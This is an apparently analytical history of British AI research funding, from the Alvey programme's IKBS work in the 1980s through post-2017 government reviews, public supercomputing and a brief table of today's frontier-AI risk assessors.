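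Outside the research council, the new name may have done more harm than good. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), which wrote reports on computing for business managers, told its readers that "no topic in computing is more confusing to management" than IKBS. Brian Flowers, by then Lord Flowers, explained the term to the Lords in 1984 with a joke, saying it was what a word processor needed to become a thought processor.

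### "Right for its day"

The SERC also commissioned a direct successor to Lighthill's survey, an October 1982 review of British AI by Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. They urged better staffing at Edinburgh and called Lighthill's report "right for its day". This judgement was convenient for the council, which could support AI again without admitting a mistake.

The phrase was also partly true of Lighthill's account of the programs of 1972. But it doesn't cover his argument against research on intelligence in general, which was no stronger in 1973 than in 1982.

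The review was also not independent of Alvey. Before writing it, Needham had advised Lighthill, commented on his report in print, gone to Tokyo, attended the Abingdon workshop and sat on the Alvey committee. The review and the Alvey report are therefore not two separate judgements that AI had recovered. They do suggest that one well-informed sceptic had become more hopeful, and his view carries some weight because he had no laboratory in the field to protect.

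Lighthill praised the Alvey report in a private letter. This was only a partial reversal, because the committee had directed AI towards industrial uses, giving it the practical purpose he had demanded, and had included no programme for general-purpose robots. Flowers, who had commissioned Lighthill's report, told the Lords that he was enthusiastic about the Alvey programme but had reservations. He thought its greatest fault was that it developed technologies without enough attention to who would use them. Neither man seems to have thought he had been wrong in 1973.

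### Why Thatcher's government agreed

Thatcher's ministers had come to office promising to leave industry to the market, and they took seven months to reply to the Alvey report. The UK Cabinet's *Minutes of Ministerial Committee on Economic Strategy* (1983) list it first for a meeting at 10 Downing Street, ahead of a new economic plan for Northern Ireland.

Officials disliked the report's vagueness, and one called it "slightly amateurish". Treasury staff informally tested such requests by replacing the name of the technology with "red jelly" and checking whether the argument still worked. If it did, the department had not shown why this technology deserved help more than any other. Alvey's proposals apparently passed this test. But nobody at the centre of government could assess the technical choices, and one official admitted that they "wouldn't be able to judge even if someone told us".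 Ministers argued about percentages and staff numbers and left the committee's choice of technologies unchanged.

There was a fierce argument over what share of research costs the government should pay. The proposal from Abingdon was that it pay all the costs of long-range research, in companies as well as universities. The Alvey committee asked for 90 per cent of companies' costs where the results needed to spread widely, mainly to help small software firms with little capital, and 50 per cent otherwise. The Treasury was prepared to accept about 60 per cent overall. According to one official who had argued for that figure, Thatcher said "fifty or nothing".

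Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced the funding terms on 28 April 1983. Universities would do about £50 million of the research and companies about £300 million. The government would pay the universities in full and the companies half, a total of £200 million, or 57 per cent of the cost. The Department of Industry would provide £110 million of this, the Ministry of Defence £40 million and the SERC £50 million. Jenkin told the Commons that 90 per cent funding would not secure enough commitment from industry, and that the department normally paid no more than a third. For teaching, the government relied on a separate scheme which, according to Hansard, provided 70 new university posts in 1983–84, compared with the 150 the Alvey committee had requested.

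These terms made the programme much easier for a free-market government to accept. Companies had asked for it, would help run it and would pay half their own costs. The research was supposed to be "pre-competitive", meaning far enough from any product that firms would not mind sharing it, so ministers did not have to choose which products to support. (The committee never defined the term, and a scientist who knew the programme said nobody knew what it meant.) The money came from existing budgets. Even the Confederation of British Industry, which usually opposed extra public spending, asked for Alvey in its submission before the 1983 Budget.

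The Labour MP Bob Cryer asked whether the plan was an admission of failure after four years of free enterprise. It was at least an exception to that policy. Georghiou thinks it remarkable that the programme survived, and repeats an allegation that Arnold Weinstock, the head of GEC, had persuaded Thatcher against her instincts. An industrialist who was involved remembered instead that Thatcher telephoned Weinstock to ask for evidence that GEC would commit people to the programme. The industrialist had to brief Weinstock first, because he expected Weinstock to ask what business it was of hers. An official who watched the process said that Weinstock was one of many people she listened to. The phone call probably reassured her more than it persuaded her.

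### Japan, the companies and the evidence

People close to the programme disagreed about why it existed. In *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, Alvey (1983) gave Japan's Fifth Generation project as the reason for his committee, and Flowers called the proposals a direct response to it. Jenkin said the industry had asked for the inquiry because it was worried about overseas competition generally. Ostler concludes from Oakley and Owen's history that the programme was not only a panicked reaction to Japan.

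The dates support Ostler. Clarke was looking for a national programme because his own budget had been cut, companies were already planning ESPRIT, and Michie and Kowalski had asked for an AI programme before anyone went to Japan. Baker told the Commons in May 1983 that the Alvey committee had known all about the discussions on ESPRIT (Hansard). Britain would probably have had a joint programme in chips and software without the Japanese announcement, though perhaps a smaller and later one.

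Japan mattered more as a way of getting ministers' attention, and nobody seems to have looked very closely at what it was planning. Oakley believed that IKBS drove the Japanese project. Ostler, who had worked at a Fujitsu laboratory in Tokyo, says that new hardware designs and logic programming drove it, and that IKBS was one possible use for them. British planners heard a cost figure of about £700 million over ten years, but Bessborough gave the Lords a figure of $500 million, then worth about £350 million. Treleaven writes in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's greatest influence abroad was on how governments organised research. That fits the British case, where ministers approved collaboration between firms on a scale they would hardly have considered a few years earlier.

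The companies had most influence over what the programme contained. Plessey, ICL and GEC had members on the committee, and they supplied half of the fourteen-person working group that helped draft the report. Kenneth Warren, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that Britain was at least ten years ahead of Japan in research and that its real weakness was marketing. If he was even roughly right, more research was an odd remedy, but research directors were likely to recommend it.

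Technical evidence about AI mattered least in the committee's decision. A few expert systems had proved useful, but the Butler Cox Foundation's report described only eleven cases in the United States, Britain and France. If the committee had found this evidence decisive, it would surely have given IKBS more than 7 per cent and would not have cut the Abingdon figure.

The SERC's own plan is the best guide to what AI would have received without the rest of the Alvey programme. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) reports that a SERC subcommittee proposed long-term IKBS research in May 1982, and that the Alvey committee's proposals four months later were similar but larger. The SERC's plan also came after Japan's announcement in Tokyo, so it does not show what the council would have done without that announcement. It does suggest that the council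 was ready to fund AI again before Alvey reported, and that the larger programme mostly affected the amount of funding.

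## What did the Alvey programme achieve?

The Alvey programme rebuilt AI research in British universities and got firms and academics used to working together. But it led to few products that sold, and most of the large companies behind it kept declining. It made the most difference to AI, which had no other British sponsor of that size, and probably the least to the electronics companies, which spent much of the money on work they already wanted to do.

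### How the programme ran

Brian Oakley left the SERC to direct the programme from 1983 to 1987, with a staff of about fifty. They worked in Millbank Tower, some distance from the main offices of the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), formerly the Department of Industry. Many were on loan from companies, and one of them said he would find it disparaging to be called a civil servant.

Each technology had a director, who drew up a strategy after open meetings with firms and universities, asked for proposals, and coached applicants on how to frame them. The directors met every Monday afternoon and decided on the larger projects together. Ostler, drawing on Oakley's own account, notes that Oakley let these meetings ramble until people more or less agreed. A steering committee of industrialists and officials sat above the directors, but one long-serving member said "we decided nothing".

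In a standard project, several firms and a university shared the work and had to let one another use the results. The firms received half funding and the university full funding. The first big contract, in April 1984, was for a £3.6 million software project involving four firms and the universities of York and Newcastle. In 1988, the programme's last year, a defence minister still described it as "pre-competitive collaborative research" (Hansard, 1988).

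Paying firms only half their costs weakened the directorate. If it had paid 90 per cent, as the Alvey committee wanted for some of the work, it could have told GEC to follow the national plan or lose nearly all the money. At 50 per cent a company could afford to refuse, so the directorate mostly funded what companies proposed. The overall objectives were also too vague for the programme to fail to meet them. For IKBS, the Alvey report had asked for research on every aspect of the subject, development of the results, and some prototypes, which almost any set of projects would have provided.

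The money went out fast. The directorate committed 90 per cent of its £200 million within 21 months, partly because firms were impatient and partly because staff feared that the Treasury would take back whatever they had not spent. Record-keeping suffered. In March 1986 a DTI inspection found that the directorate still had no central system for tracking projects and spending. Its email service was so awkward that only 600 of nearly 2,000 participants had registered, and it carried about forty messages a day. (One of the programme's four technologies was the interface between people and computers.)

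### What AI got

Partly for this reason, figures for the cost of IKBS differ. The Alvey committee had planned for £26 million. David Thomas, who directed the IKBS work, told the programme's 1986 conference that IKBS had cost £43.3 million, including nearly £9 million for infrastructure and management. An official total for April 1986 was £33.9 million without those overheads. The figure given at the 1987 conference was £34.7 million, and a confidential report of June 1987 gave £32.9 million.

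All of these are above the plan, and the real excess was larger than it looks. The committee's £26 million included the share that firms would pay, whereas the later totals count only public money. Firms put in perhaps another £18 million, which brings IKBS to about £51 million, or 15 per cent of everything spent on the programme's technologies by June 1987. The committee had given it 7 per cent. (Nobody measured what firms really contributed. The estimate assumes that they matched their grants.)

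However, just over half of the public money in the IKBS budget, £16.9 million of the £32.9 million, went on new kinds of computer that could work on many parts of a problem at once. The directorate added this research to the original plan after some 200 specialists met at Warwick University in July 1984, and Georghiou describes it as effectively a separate sub-programme. Its main project, Flagship, brought together ICL, Plessey, Imperial College and Manchester University and, at £16 million, was the most expensive in the whole programme. The rest of the IKBS budget, about £16 million, went to AI as most people would understand it. That was still much more than AI had been getting, but the reported doubling of its budget was mostly due to spending on hardware.

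### Uncles, clubs and journeymen

IKBS had 103 projects, more than any other technology. Firms and universities worked together on 47 of them, firms worked alone on 7, and universities worked alone on 49. The directorate waived its collaboration rule for those 49 and appointed someone from industry to take a friendly interest in the research and keep it somewhere near practical use. People called these "uncle" projects.

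British industry had few people who could do AI research. In November 1984 Oakley said that he was getting very worried about IKBS, and that the amount of research going on in industry was "just too small". More than half of the 46 firms that eventually took part joined only one project. Universities did not have this shortage, and by the middle of 1985 they and their partners had submitted 158 applications for research grants in the subject, of which the directorate had approved 72. Imperial College had the most projects, followed by Edinburgh and then Sussex, so Edinburgh and Sussex, the two centres that had survived the Lighthill years, were again among the best funded in the country.

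The directorate also tried to create customers. Firms in the same line of business could join a club to build an expert system together, each paying £10,000, which the directorate matched. Nine such clubs existed by mid-1986. Separate research clubs, on subjects such as vision, speech and logic programming, let people on different projects compare results. Under a "journeyman" scheme, employees spent six months learning AI at Imperial College or at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, where they worked on a problem of their employer's. Thirty-six people from 29 organisations had trained by May 1987, a small number for a national programme. Donald Michie had helped to found the Turing Institute in 1983, a year after he accepted early retirement from Edinburgh.

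The projects varied widely. British Aerospace, GEC, Plessey and Queen Mary College spent £1.25 million on a vision system that would work out the shape of objects from how they moved across a picture. Westland Helicopters and two partners worked on a system for monitoring gearboxes. A Cambridge project to adapt a British computer for logic programs collapsed after nine months, when both its research staff left.

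Someone inside the programme compared this work with research abroad. They described the new computer designs, the part of the budget least like AI, as "probably the envy of the world". They thought the speech research was as good as anybody's for the money, and that vision had started well because several very good researchers had come back from the United States. They rated knowledge-based systems, the area that gave IKBS its name, as only reasonable, and people in Britain still bought American software, such as KEE and ART, to build them.

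### Benefits and dictation

The large demonstrators were supposed to show what the technologies could do together, in products that would open new markets within five to seven years. Two of them depended heavily on AI.

One Alvey project was a £7 million system for the Department of Health and Social Security, which ICL and Logica built with three universities. They planned to put the rules and everyday practice of the benefits system into knowledge bases, so that a program could advise officials and, eventually, claimants. The project's leader hoped that people would one day use machines in libraries and hypermarkets to find out what they were owed. Benefits suited this approach better than most subjects because officials had already written down many of the rules, and the team did not have to get them by interviewing experts. The team showed part of the system working in July 1987. By then,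 some of the department's staff saw it as a threat to their jobs.

The other was Plessey's attempt, with Edinburgh, Loughborough and Imperial College, to build a word processor that would type what its user said. The budget was £7.5 million over five years. By the spring of 1986 the system's dictionary had 5,000 words, and the team was aiming for more than 20,000 by 1989. The project met its targets, and Edinburgh had started selling one of its programs. Plessey stopped the project in 1987, saying that it could not raise the money in the City, lacked the marketing skills, and had no computer powerful enough to run the system. By then the project was more than halfway through its planned life and had used less than a fifth of its budget.

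I think Plessey's retreat counts, if anything, against Lighthill's claim that large expenditure on recognising ordinary speech was wholly wasted, though it could have been taken as confirmation. In 1990 an American company, Dragon Systems, began selling a dictation program with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, though users had to pause between words. Plessey's target was therefore ambitious but not foolish, and two of the company's three reasons for giving up were about business.

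### Grading the projects

In 1986 the directorate's monitoring officers graded 185 projects involving industry on a scale from excellent to bad. The table gives the share they rated good or excellent.

| Technology | Progress | Exploitation | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| Software engineering | 73% | 39% | 42% |
| IKBS | 73% | 26% | 46% |
| Human-machine interface | 68% | 22% | 63% |

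The progress column is a poor measure of quality. Officers rated nearly three quarters of projects above average, so an above-average grade means little, and a project with an easy plan could make excellent progress. The grades probably do identify the projects that were in serious trouble, which in IKBS was about one in ten.

The figures in the exploitation column are hard to interpret. Pre-competitive research should have produced little to sell after three years. If two fifths of the chip and software projects were already finding good commercial uses, some of those firms were presumably using public money to finish things they had nearly built. On that reading, the lower figure for IKBS, 26 per cent, means that AI researchers were among the few people doing what the programme had asked for.

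The less flattering reading, which also has some support, is that firms could not use what the researchers produced. The officers rated exploitation as poor or bad in 23 per cent of IKBS projects, the highest share for any of the four technologies, and academics on the projects complained about their industrial partners. Each reading is probably true of some projects, but the grades don't show which.

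### Auditors and evaluators

Parliament's auditors looked at the programme before it had finished. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (March 1988) was a value-for-money study, which checks whether a department has spent its money economically, efficiently and effectively. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee followed with a report of the same title in the same session (1988). Both reports came too early to judge the products, since the largest demonstrator, a GEC project on computer-controlled manufacturing, was not due to finish until about 1990.

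The DTI and the research council had also commissioned a more unusual evaluation, in which teams from the universities of Manchester and Sussex followed the programme from its start in 1983 until 1990, two years after its official end. Guy and Georghiou (1989) explained the approach to a United Nations seminar in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research*. Evaluators who are there throughout can record what participants hope for before anyone knows the result, instead of relying on memories that differ depending on whether the project succeeded. One of the directors thought the programme was "over-evaluated". But following a programme closely does not show what its firms would have done without it, because every firm under study had taken the money.

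According to Georghiou, who worked on the final report, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), the evaluation teams judged that the programme had largely met its technological objectives. It had created a large community of researchers, strengthened the academic base in AI and established a new competence in British industry. But few firms were willing or able to exploit the results. Projects also had trouble recruiting and keeping staff, and the rules hindered their work. One project stalled because its contract required it to use a British computer that somebody considered far inferior to the American equivalent.

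The directorate had made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it bought the Series 63, a new and untried GEC computer, in bulk for the programme's researchers, purely out of patriotism. Oakley later called the purchase an expensive mistake, and it hurt the AI researchers more than the software engineers. Ostler complains that nobody estimated the damage in money or lost working time. The episode must have been familiar to anyone who remembered Edinburgh pleading for an American DEC-10 in 1971.

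Oakley's verdict in *Look Back in Alvey* was close to the evaluators'. He listed better collaboration, a pool of highly skilled technologists, and new techniques in industry among the benefits, but admitted that the programme had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He blamed the economy, above all the high interest rates that had discouraged British firms from investing for years. Plessey's trouble raising money fits this explanation. But firms developing chips faced the same interest rates as firms developing expert systems and, by the officers' grades, did much better at exploiting their research, so AI must have had problems of its own.

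Newspapers treated the 1991 evaluation as a judgement on industrial policy. *The Independent* concluded in a leading article that government could usefully support education and training but should not try to create a new industry. This went well beyond the conclusions of the evaluators, who thought much of the research had succeeded. As with the Lighthill report, those who reported the findings left out the favourable ones.

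### The programme that never followed

Both the Abingdon workshop and the Alvey committee had said that IKBS needed ten years. By 1986 the money was running out, and a committee under Austin Bide, of the drug company Glaxo, met to propose what should come next. It had 26 members, many more than Alvey's, and included companies that used computers, such as Barclays Bank and Sainsbury's, as well as companies that made them.

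Bide's committee reported in November 1986 and asked for more than £1 billion over five years. About £550 million would go on research and some £500 million on applying the results, with the government paying £300 million and £125 million of these sums respectively. Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that about $75 million of the research money was for academics. AI no longer had its own budget. The committee put IKBS under "systems and software", where it would compete with everything else for £200 million. Ostler, who was responsible for IKBS at the DTI from 1988, found that the idea of a ten-year programme had been entirely forgotten.

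The committee had learned from Alvey that research without customers leads to few products. But it responded by asking for public money close to the market, where Thatcher's government least wanted to spend it. Kenneth Clarke, the minister responsible, told the programme's conference in July 1987 that the nearer research came to the market, the more industry should pay. In November, a year after the report, ministers were still considering it (Hansard, 1987).

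The delay itself did damage. In August 1987 GEC pulled out of several of its Alvey chip projects, citing uncertainty about the government's intentions, and that autumn the evaluators warned that research teams were already breaking up. In April 1988 the MP Jeremy Bray complained that the lack of a successor had "left a void in Government support", especially for applying new techniques (Hansard, 1988). By then ministers were relying more on ESPRIT.

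The DTI eventually ran a smaller scheme. Ostler puts it at less than £60 million over three years, against Alvey's £200 million over five, so the yearly rate fell by at least half. The government also set much tighter limits on what it would pay towards a company's costs, and few firms applied. The scheme's director, Timothy Walker, argued for stopping. If Alvey had broken down the barriers to collaboration, he reasoned, the job was done, and if it hadn't, there was no point in trying again. Ostler replies that research depends on people who expect the work to continue, and that a government which creates a community of researchers and then withdraws most of the money makes their position less certain than before. This seems right for the universities, whose staff couldn't turn to shareholders, but less convincing for GEC.

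### The market for expert systems

While ministers were deciding, the commercial boom in AI ended, first in the United States. Many of the best tools for building expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could now run the same software for much less money. Companies had also discovered that expert systems needed continual updating. DEC had to keep rewriting the rules of XCON, the program that configured its computers, because it kept changing its products.

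British firms were exposed to the American slump because they had been buying American tools and so few had built an AI business of their own. Georghiou thinks that the general lack of commercial follow-up to Alvey left a sense of under-achievement and contributed to a second AI winter, though less explicitly than Lighthill had contributed to the first. The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim, since the slump would have reached Britain whatever the DTI did, and no official report in these years recommended an end to AI funding. The government had only declined to keep funding it at the same rate. But a larger successor programme would have protected the universities from the worst of the slump, as Alvey money had protected them from the SERC's thin budgets a few years earlier.

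### What would have happened anyway?

Companies often admitted openly that the programme supported research they already wanted to do. One software industrialist said his firm had joined for that reason, and another said the large firms already had their biggest projects ready to start. Bill Fawcett, who directed the work on chips, thought this was to be expected. He reasoned that if he was paying GEC and Plessey for work they would never have done themselves, either the programme or the companies had made a mistake.

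Georghiou's best example of a long-term commercial benefit has this problem. Racal led the demonstrator project on mobile information systems, which he describes as an important step towards Vodafone, the cellular telephone service the company launched in 1985. But Racal had won its licence to run a cellular network in December 1982, four months before ministers approved the Alvey programme, and it would surely have built the network without a grant. His other example, that Microsoft was still putting Alvey's ideas about object-oriented programming into practice 25 years later, is weaker because those ideas came from Norway and California in the 1960s and 1970s.

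The habit of collaboration is easier to credit to Alvey. Nearly everyone involved praised the collaboration, and consortia of firms and universities became a normal way to spend research money in Britain. Georghiou also credits Alvey with providing a template for ESPRIT, but planning for ESPRIT began first, so the influence must have run both ways.

The programme did not rescue Plessey or ICL. GEC and the German firm Siemens took over Plessey in 1989, and a year later Fujitsu of Japan bought control of ICL, one of the British firms the programme was supposed to defend against Japanese competition. Ostler judged in 1990 that Britain had a smaller chip industry than when Alvey began.

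In AI, by contrast, hardly any British company would have paid for the IKBS research without Alvey, though the SERC would probably have funded some of it. The 49 projects that universities ran alone are the clearest case of work that needed Alvey's money. The programme was therefore most useful where its commercial results were among the worst, and this work would look like a failure if judged by its products.

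Alvey's effect on the supply of specialists outlasted its projects. One industrialist estimated that Britain had 700 or 800 specialists available to work on the programme at the start and at least 2,000 by 1986. Alvey was not solely responsible for this growth, because the Department of Education paid separately for training. Ministers told the Lords that the department's scheme for 1983–84 alone included 1,000 extra postgraduate studentships and 45 fellowships in information technology (Hansard, 1983). At Edinburgh, though, the link to Alvey is direct, because Jim Howe's department grew with the programme's funding.

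The most successful AI software connected with the programme was POPLOG, a set of tools for building AI programs that researchers at Sussex had written before Alvey existed. They based it on a descendant of POP-2, a language from Michie's group at Edinburgh in the 1960s. Systems Designers, a software company, sold POPLOG around the world, and Alvey paid Sussex and the company a little over £280,000 to improve it. More than 600 sites had licences by the mid-1980s.

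## What did British reviews of AI lead to after 2017?

The reviews led to more training places and to public computers that university researchers use heavily, but they had little visible effect on which problems researchers chose. Ministers already wanted to back AI when they ordered the reviews, as they had with Alvey, and private money was entering the field far faster than public money. Public supercomputing is the clearest example of how long a review's influence can last. One government promised a machine, the next cancelled it, and ten months later the ministers who had cancelled it restored most of the money.

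### Hall, Pesenti and the sector deal

In January 2017 a government paper on industrial strategy named AI as a major opportunity for Britain. Two months later, according to a UK government press release (2017), ministers announced a review of how to grow the AI industry. They gave it to Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech.

The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists Hall and Pesenti's 18 recommendations, only three of which came under the heading of research. Where the Alvey committee had priced a list of technologies, Hall and Pesenti wanted industry to sponsor 300 master's students, the government and universities to create at least 200 more PhD places, and an AI Council to coordinate it all. One of the research recommendations was about licensing inventions. Another was that the Alan Turing Institute,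 then a partnership of five universities, should become the national institute for AI. The third was that research bodies should pool their demand for computing and negotiate on behalf of British researchers. This was a modest request at the time, but computing later became the most expensive item in British AI policy.

The government replied in April 2018 with the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with more than fifty companies and organisations that ministers valued at almost £1 billion. UKAuthority's *New document highlights £1 billion funding to promote development of artificial intelligence* divides the total into £603 million of new money and £342 million from existing budgets. Most of the existing money had been meant for connected and self-driving vehicles, according to National Technology News's *UK seals £1bn AI deal*. Almost £300 million of the new money was private, leaving a little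 over £300 million of new public money, about a third of the total.

The deal promised 1,000 government-funded PhDs by 2025, five times the reviewers' minimum, and created the council they had asked for. By 2021, according to the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021), Hall was the deal's skills champion and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was advising the government's Office for AI. The government has since marked the deal as withdrawn.

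Ten days before the deal, a House of Lords select committee led by Lord Clement-Jones published *AI in the UK* (2018), which ministers had not commissioned. The committee thought Britain was well placed to lead the world in developing AI and in its ethics. It also consulted the official evaluation of the Alvey programme to see how Britain had managed AI before, as Georghiou noted with interest. The evaluation was 27 years old by then, but its warning about unexploited research was still useful.

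The committee's successors published a follow-up, *No Room for Complacency*, in December 2020. Peers did not debate it until 25 May 2022 (Parallel Parliament, 2022), six months before ChatGPT came out.

### The machine that ministers cancelled

In 2022 the government asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who also led research at Google, to review the country's computing needs. In March 2023 he recommended that it immediately buy at least 3,000 top-end AI chips for researchers and build an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Within days the government promised £900 million for both. In October it chose Edinburgh for the exascale computer.

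The chips became the AI Research Resource, two supercomputers that researchers can apply to use, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for expanding the Research Resource, saying that the Conservatives had announced both without setting any money aside. The Conservatives disagreed. Two years later, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) still described the arguments as protracted.

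In June 2025 Labour announced a £750 million machine at Edinburgh after all. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, started looking for a supplier at the end of July 2026 and expects to name one early in 2027 (EPCC 2026). The service should open in the first quarter of 2028, five years after Ghahramani reported. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called it disappointing that Britain had not moved faster, but acknowledged that the delay had given scientists time to adapt their programs to the new kind of chip. He was more critical of UKRI, which he said had "inexplicably" decided to close ARCHER2, the existing national machine, more than twelve months before its replacement will arrive.

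Ghahramani's recommendation therefore survived the change of government, but with a gap in the service. It probably survived because the need was real and easy to explain, and because Edinburgh had spent years preparing the site. By 2020 the university had installed a 30-megavolt-ampere power supply in the building with the help of a regional investment deal.

(There is a second £750 million machine, which is easy to confuse with the first. In June 2026 ministers announced it in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, as part of a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes it as a system of mixed chips, due in 2030, that will join the AI Research Resource. The Edinburgh machine is for science in general, including weather, aircraft and drug discovery.)

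In July 2026 a new Prime Minister broke up the science department that had run this work. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office and science went to an enlarged business department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

### Clifford's fifty actions

Labour had meanwhile commissioned its own review from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the state's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The government published his AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Its 50 recommendations included a twentyfold expansion of public AI computing by 2030.

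A year later ministers announced that they had met 38 of the 50 recommendations. The progress report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists five "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get easier planning and access to power, with £28.2 billion of investment. Companies had delivered over a million free AI courses. Feng Li (2026), in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, complained that such figures measure activity, not economic results. The complaint is fair, since one of the plan's largest items, the Sovereign AI Unit for backing British companies, had up to £500 million but its main phase was not due to start until April 2026.

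Nearly all of the UK's planned twentyfold expansion of public AI computing seems to be still to come. Capacity rose from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025, and the target is 420, according to the infographic that accompanies the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The update presents the opening of Isambard-AI in July 2025 as progress towards the target, but 420 is twenty times 21, so Isambard-AI seems to be part of the starting point.

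| Review | Main requests | Money promised | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Pesenti, 2017 | PhD and master's places, national AI institute, AI Council | £603m new, about half of it private; £342m from existing budgets | Council set up; 1,000 PhDs promised by 2025 |
| Ghahramani, 2023 | AI chips for researchers, exascale machine | £900m at first | £250m first stage of the AI Research Resource running; Edinburgh machine cancelled, restored at £750m, due 2028 |
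| Clifford, 2025 | Twentyfold public computing, growth zones, support for British AI firms | £2bn for computing; up to £500m for the Sovereign AI Unit | 38 of 50 actions met by January 2026, by the government's count |

The table has no column for money spent because the official updates rarely give it. They mostly list sums that ministers have committed, earmarked or announced. Anyone repeating the National Audit Office's 1988 exercise on these programmes would have to start with the accounts.

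### Where the forecasts came from

Each plan for industry cited a large economic gain from AI. Hall and Pesenti's figure was £630 billion for the British economy by 2035, as Research Live's *Government review outlines plan for UK to become AI ‘world leader’* reported. They took it from the consultancy Accenture. Clifford's figure was £400 billion by 2030.

In October 2026 an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, asked what evidence supported the £400 billion growth figure. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that it came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) compares it with the government's own estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion. Narayan called the new estimates "hugely uncertain" but did not withdraw the £400 billion figure.

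The Alvey committee had offered no cost-benefit analysis, which in hindsight was a little more honest than borrowing one from a company that sells AI. Whether there was an analysis probably made no difference to either decision. Ministers who had already chosen to invest needed a number for the press release. Public First had at least said that the £400 billion it estimated would come only "under the right conditions".

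### The sums beside Alvey's

Consumer prices have risen a little more than threefold since the mid-1980s, so the government's £200 million for Alvey is roughly £650 million in 2026 money, or nearer £900 million by the older retail price index. The IKBS budget of about £33 million is a little over £100 million now.

On that basis, the 2018 deal was smaller than it looked. Its roughly £300 million of new public money is worth about £400 million in 2026, which is well under Alvey's total but around four times what Alvey gave to AI. The £2 billion for computing, however, is about three times the whole Alvey programme, and the Edinburgh machine alone costs more than Alvey did.

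The British economy has also grown. Alvey, the 1983 programme for chips and software, cost about 0.01 per cent of national output a year. Spending £2 billion on AI over five years takes only a slightly larger share, although ministers describe the technology as a key driver of economic strength.

Private investment has changed far more. The government put more money into Alvey than industry did, but the official infographic now lists £68 billion of private investment pledged since January 2025, about 34 times the public money for computing. Some of that may never be spent, and a foreign company's data centre may do very little for British research. But the leading British AI firms had raised more than £20 billion of private capital by January 2026, according to City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026). By either measure, the government is now a minor investor in the field.

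### Did the reviews steer anything?

There is a strong case that the reviews merely followed developments in AI. By 2017 Google had owned DeepMind for three years, and companies' demand for AI researchers was drawing them out of British universities. Hall and Pesenti's review did not create that demand. None of its 18 recommendations favoured one approach to AI over another, whereas Lighthill's report had divided the field into work worth doing and work that wasn't. Without the review, British researchers would very likely have kept working on neural networks, like researchers elsewhere.

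The one recent example of steering is a small one from June 2026, when UKRI put £60 million into two laboratories. One, led by University College London, will develop open-source AI for widely available hardware. The other, led by Oxford, will look for ways for AI to learn without vast central computers. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, describes the choice as an admission that Britain cannot compete with the big technology companies on cash and chips. Companies with many chips have less reason to work on these problems, so a public funder can make a difference with a modest sum. However, the idea seems to have come from the research council rather than a review.

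The best defence of the reviews is that they led to public funding for things that firms would not have funded. A company that trains a doctoral student for four years may lose the student to a competitor, so companies pay for fewer PhDs than the country could use. The argument is weaker for the million short courses, which AI companies supplied and which presumably also win them customers.

Public investment in AI computing has worked well. London Economics evaluated the first stage of the AI Research Resource for the government and, according to Salmon's summary, found that researchers at 43 universities had used it for 414 projects. The speed of construction was "remarkable" by the standards of public works, and about two fifths of users said that the resource had led to a new innovation, product or service. Few of those academics could have paid for commercial computing on that scale.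 The two fifths is probably an upper limit, because users of a free service tend to speak well of it and the evaluation had no comparison group. A companion study put the return on Britain's public AI computing at £6 for every £1, but that estimate comes from the same government that built the machines.

It is unclear how much of the need this meets. The consultancy Technopolis, also working for the government, estimated that national facilities supply around 15 per cent of British demand for advanced computing, and that total demand is 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia's H100 chip. Those two figures can't both describe chip-hours, because 33 billion hours a year would take nearly four million chips running day and night, and Isambard-AI has about 5,400. The 15 per cent probably reflects responses to the survey, which Technopolis warned had drawn too many users of the national machines.

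Technopolis also expects demand to reach 1.1 trillion hours by 2031, about thirty times the present level. If that is roughly right, public computing capacity will grow more slowly than demand even if the government meets its twentyfold target. Britain's public computing is already falling behind that of other countries. Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful computer in the world in November 2025 and the fifteenth a year later.

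## How do governments assess the risks of frontier AI today?

Governments mostly assess frontier AI by testing models that companies voluntarily make available. Britain's testers have published a great deal, but no law obliges companies to give them access. The European Union has such a law, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the White House has begun to influence who else may test a new model, and when. Two international panels review published research but do no testing.

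### The assessors and their powers

| Assessor | Began | Can it compel a developer to cooperate? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain | 2023 | No | Tests of models, many of them before release |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | 2023, under another name | No | Tests and technical guidance |
| AI Office, European Commission | 2024 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the EU's AI Act |
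| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | No | Reviews of published research |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | No | A yearly summary of research |

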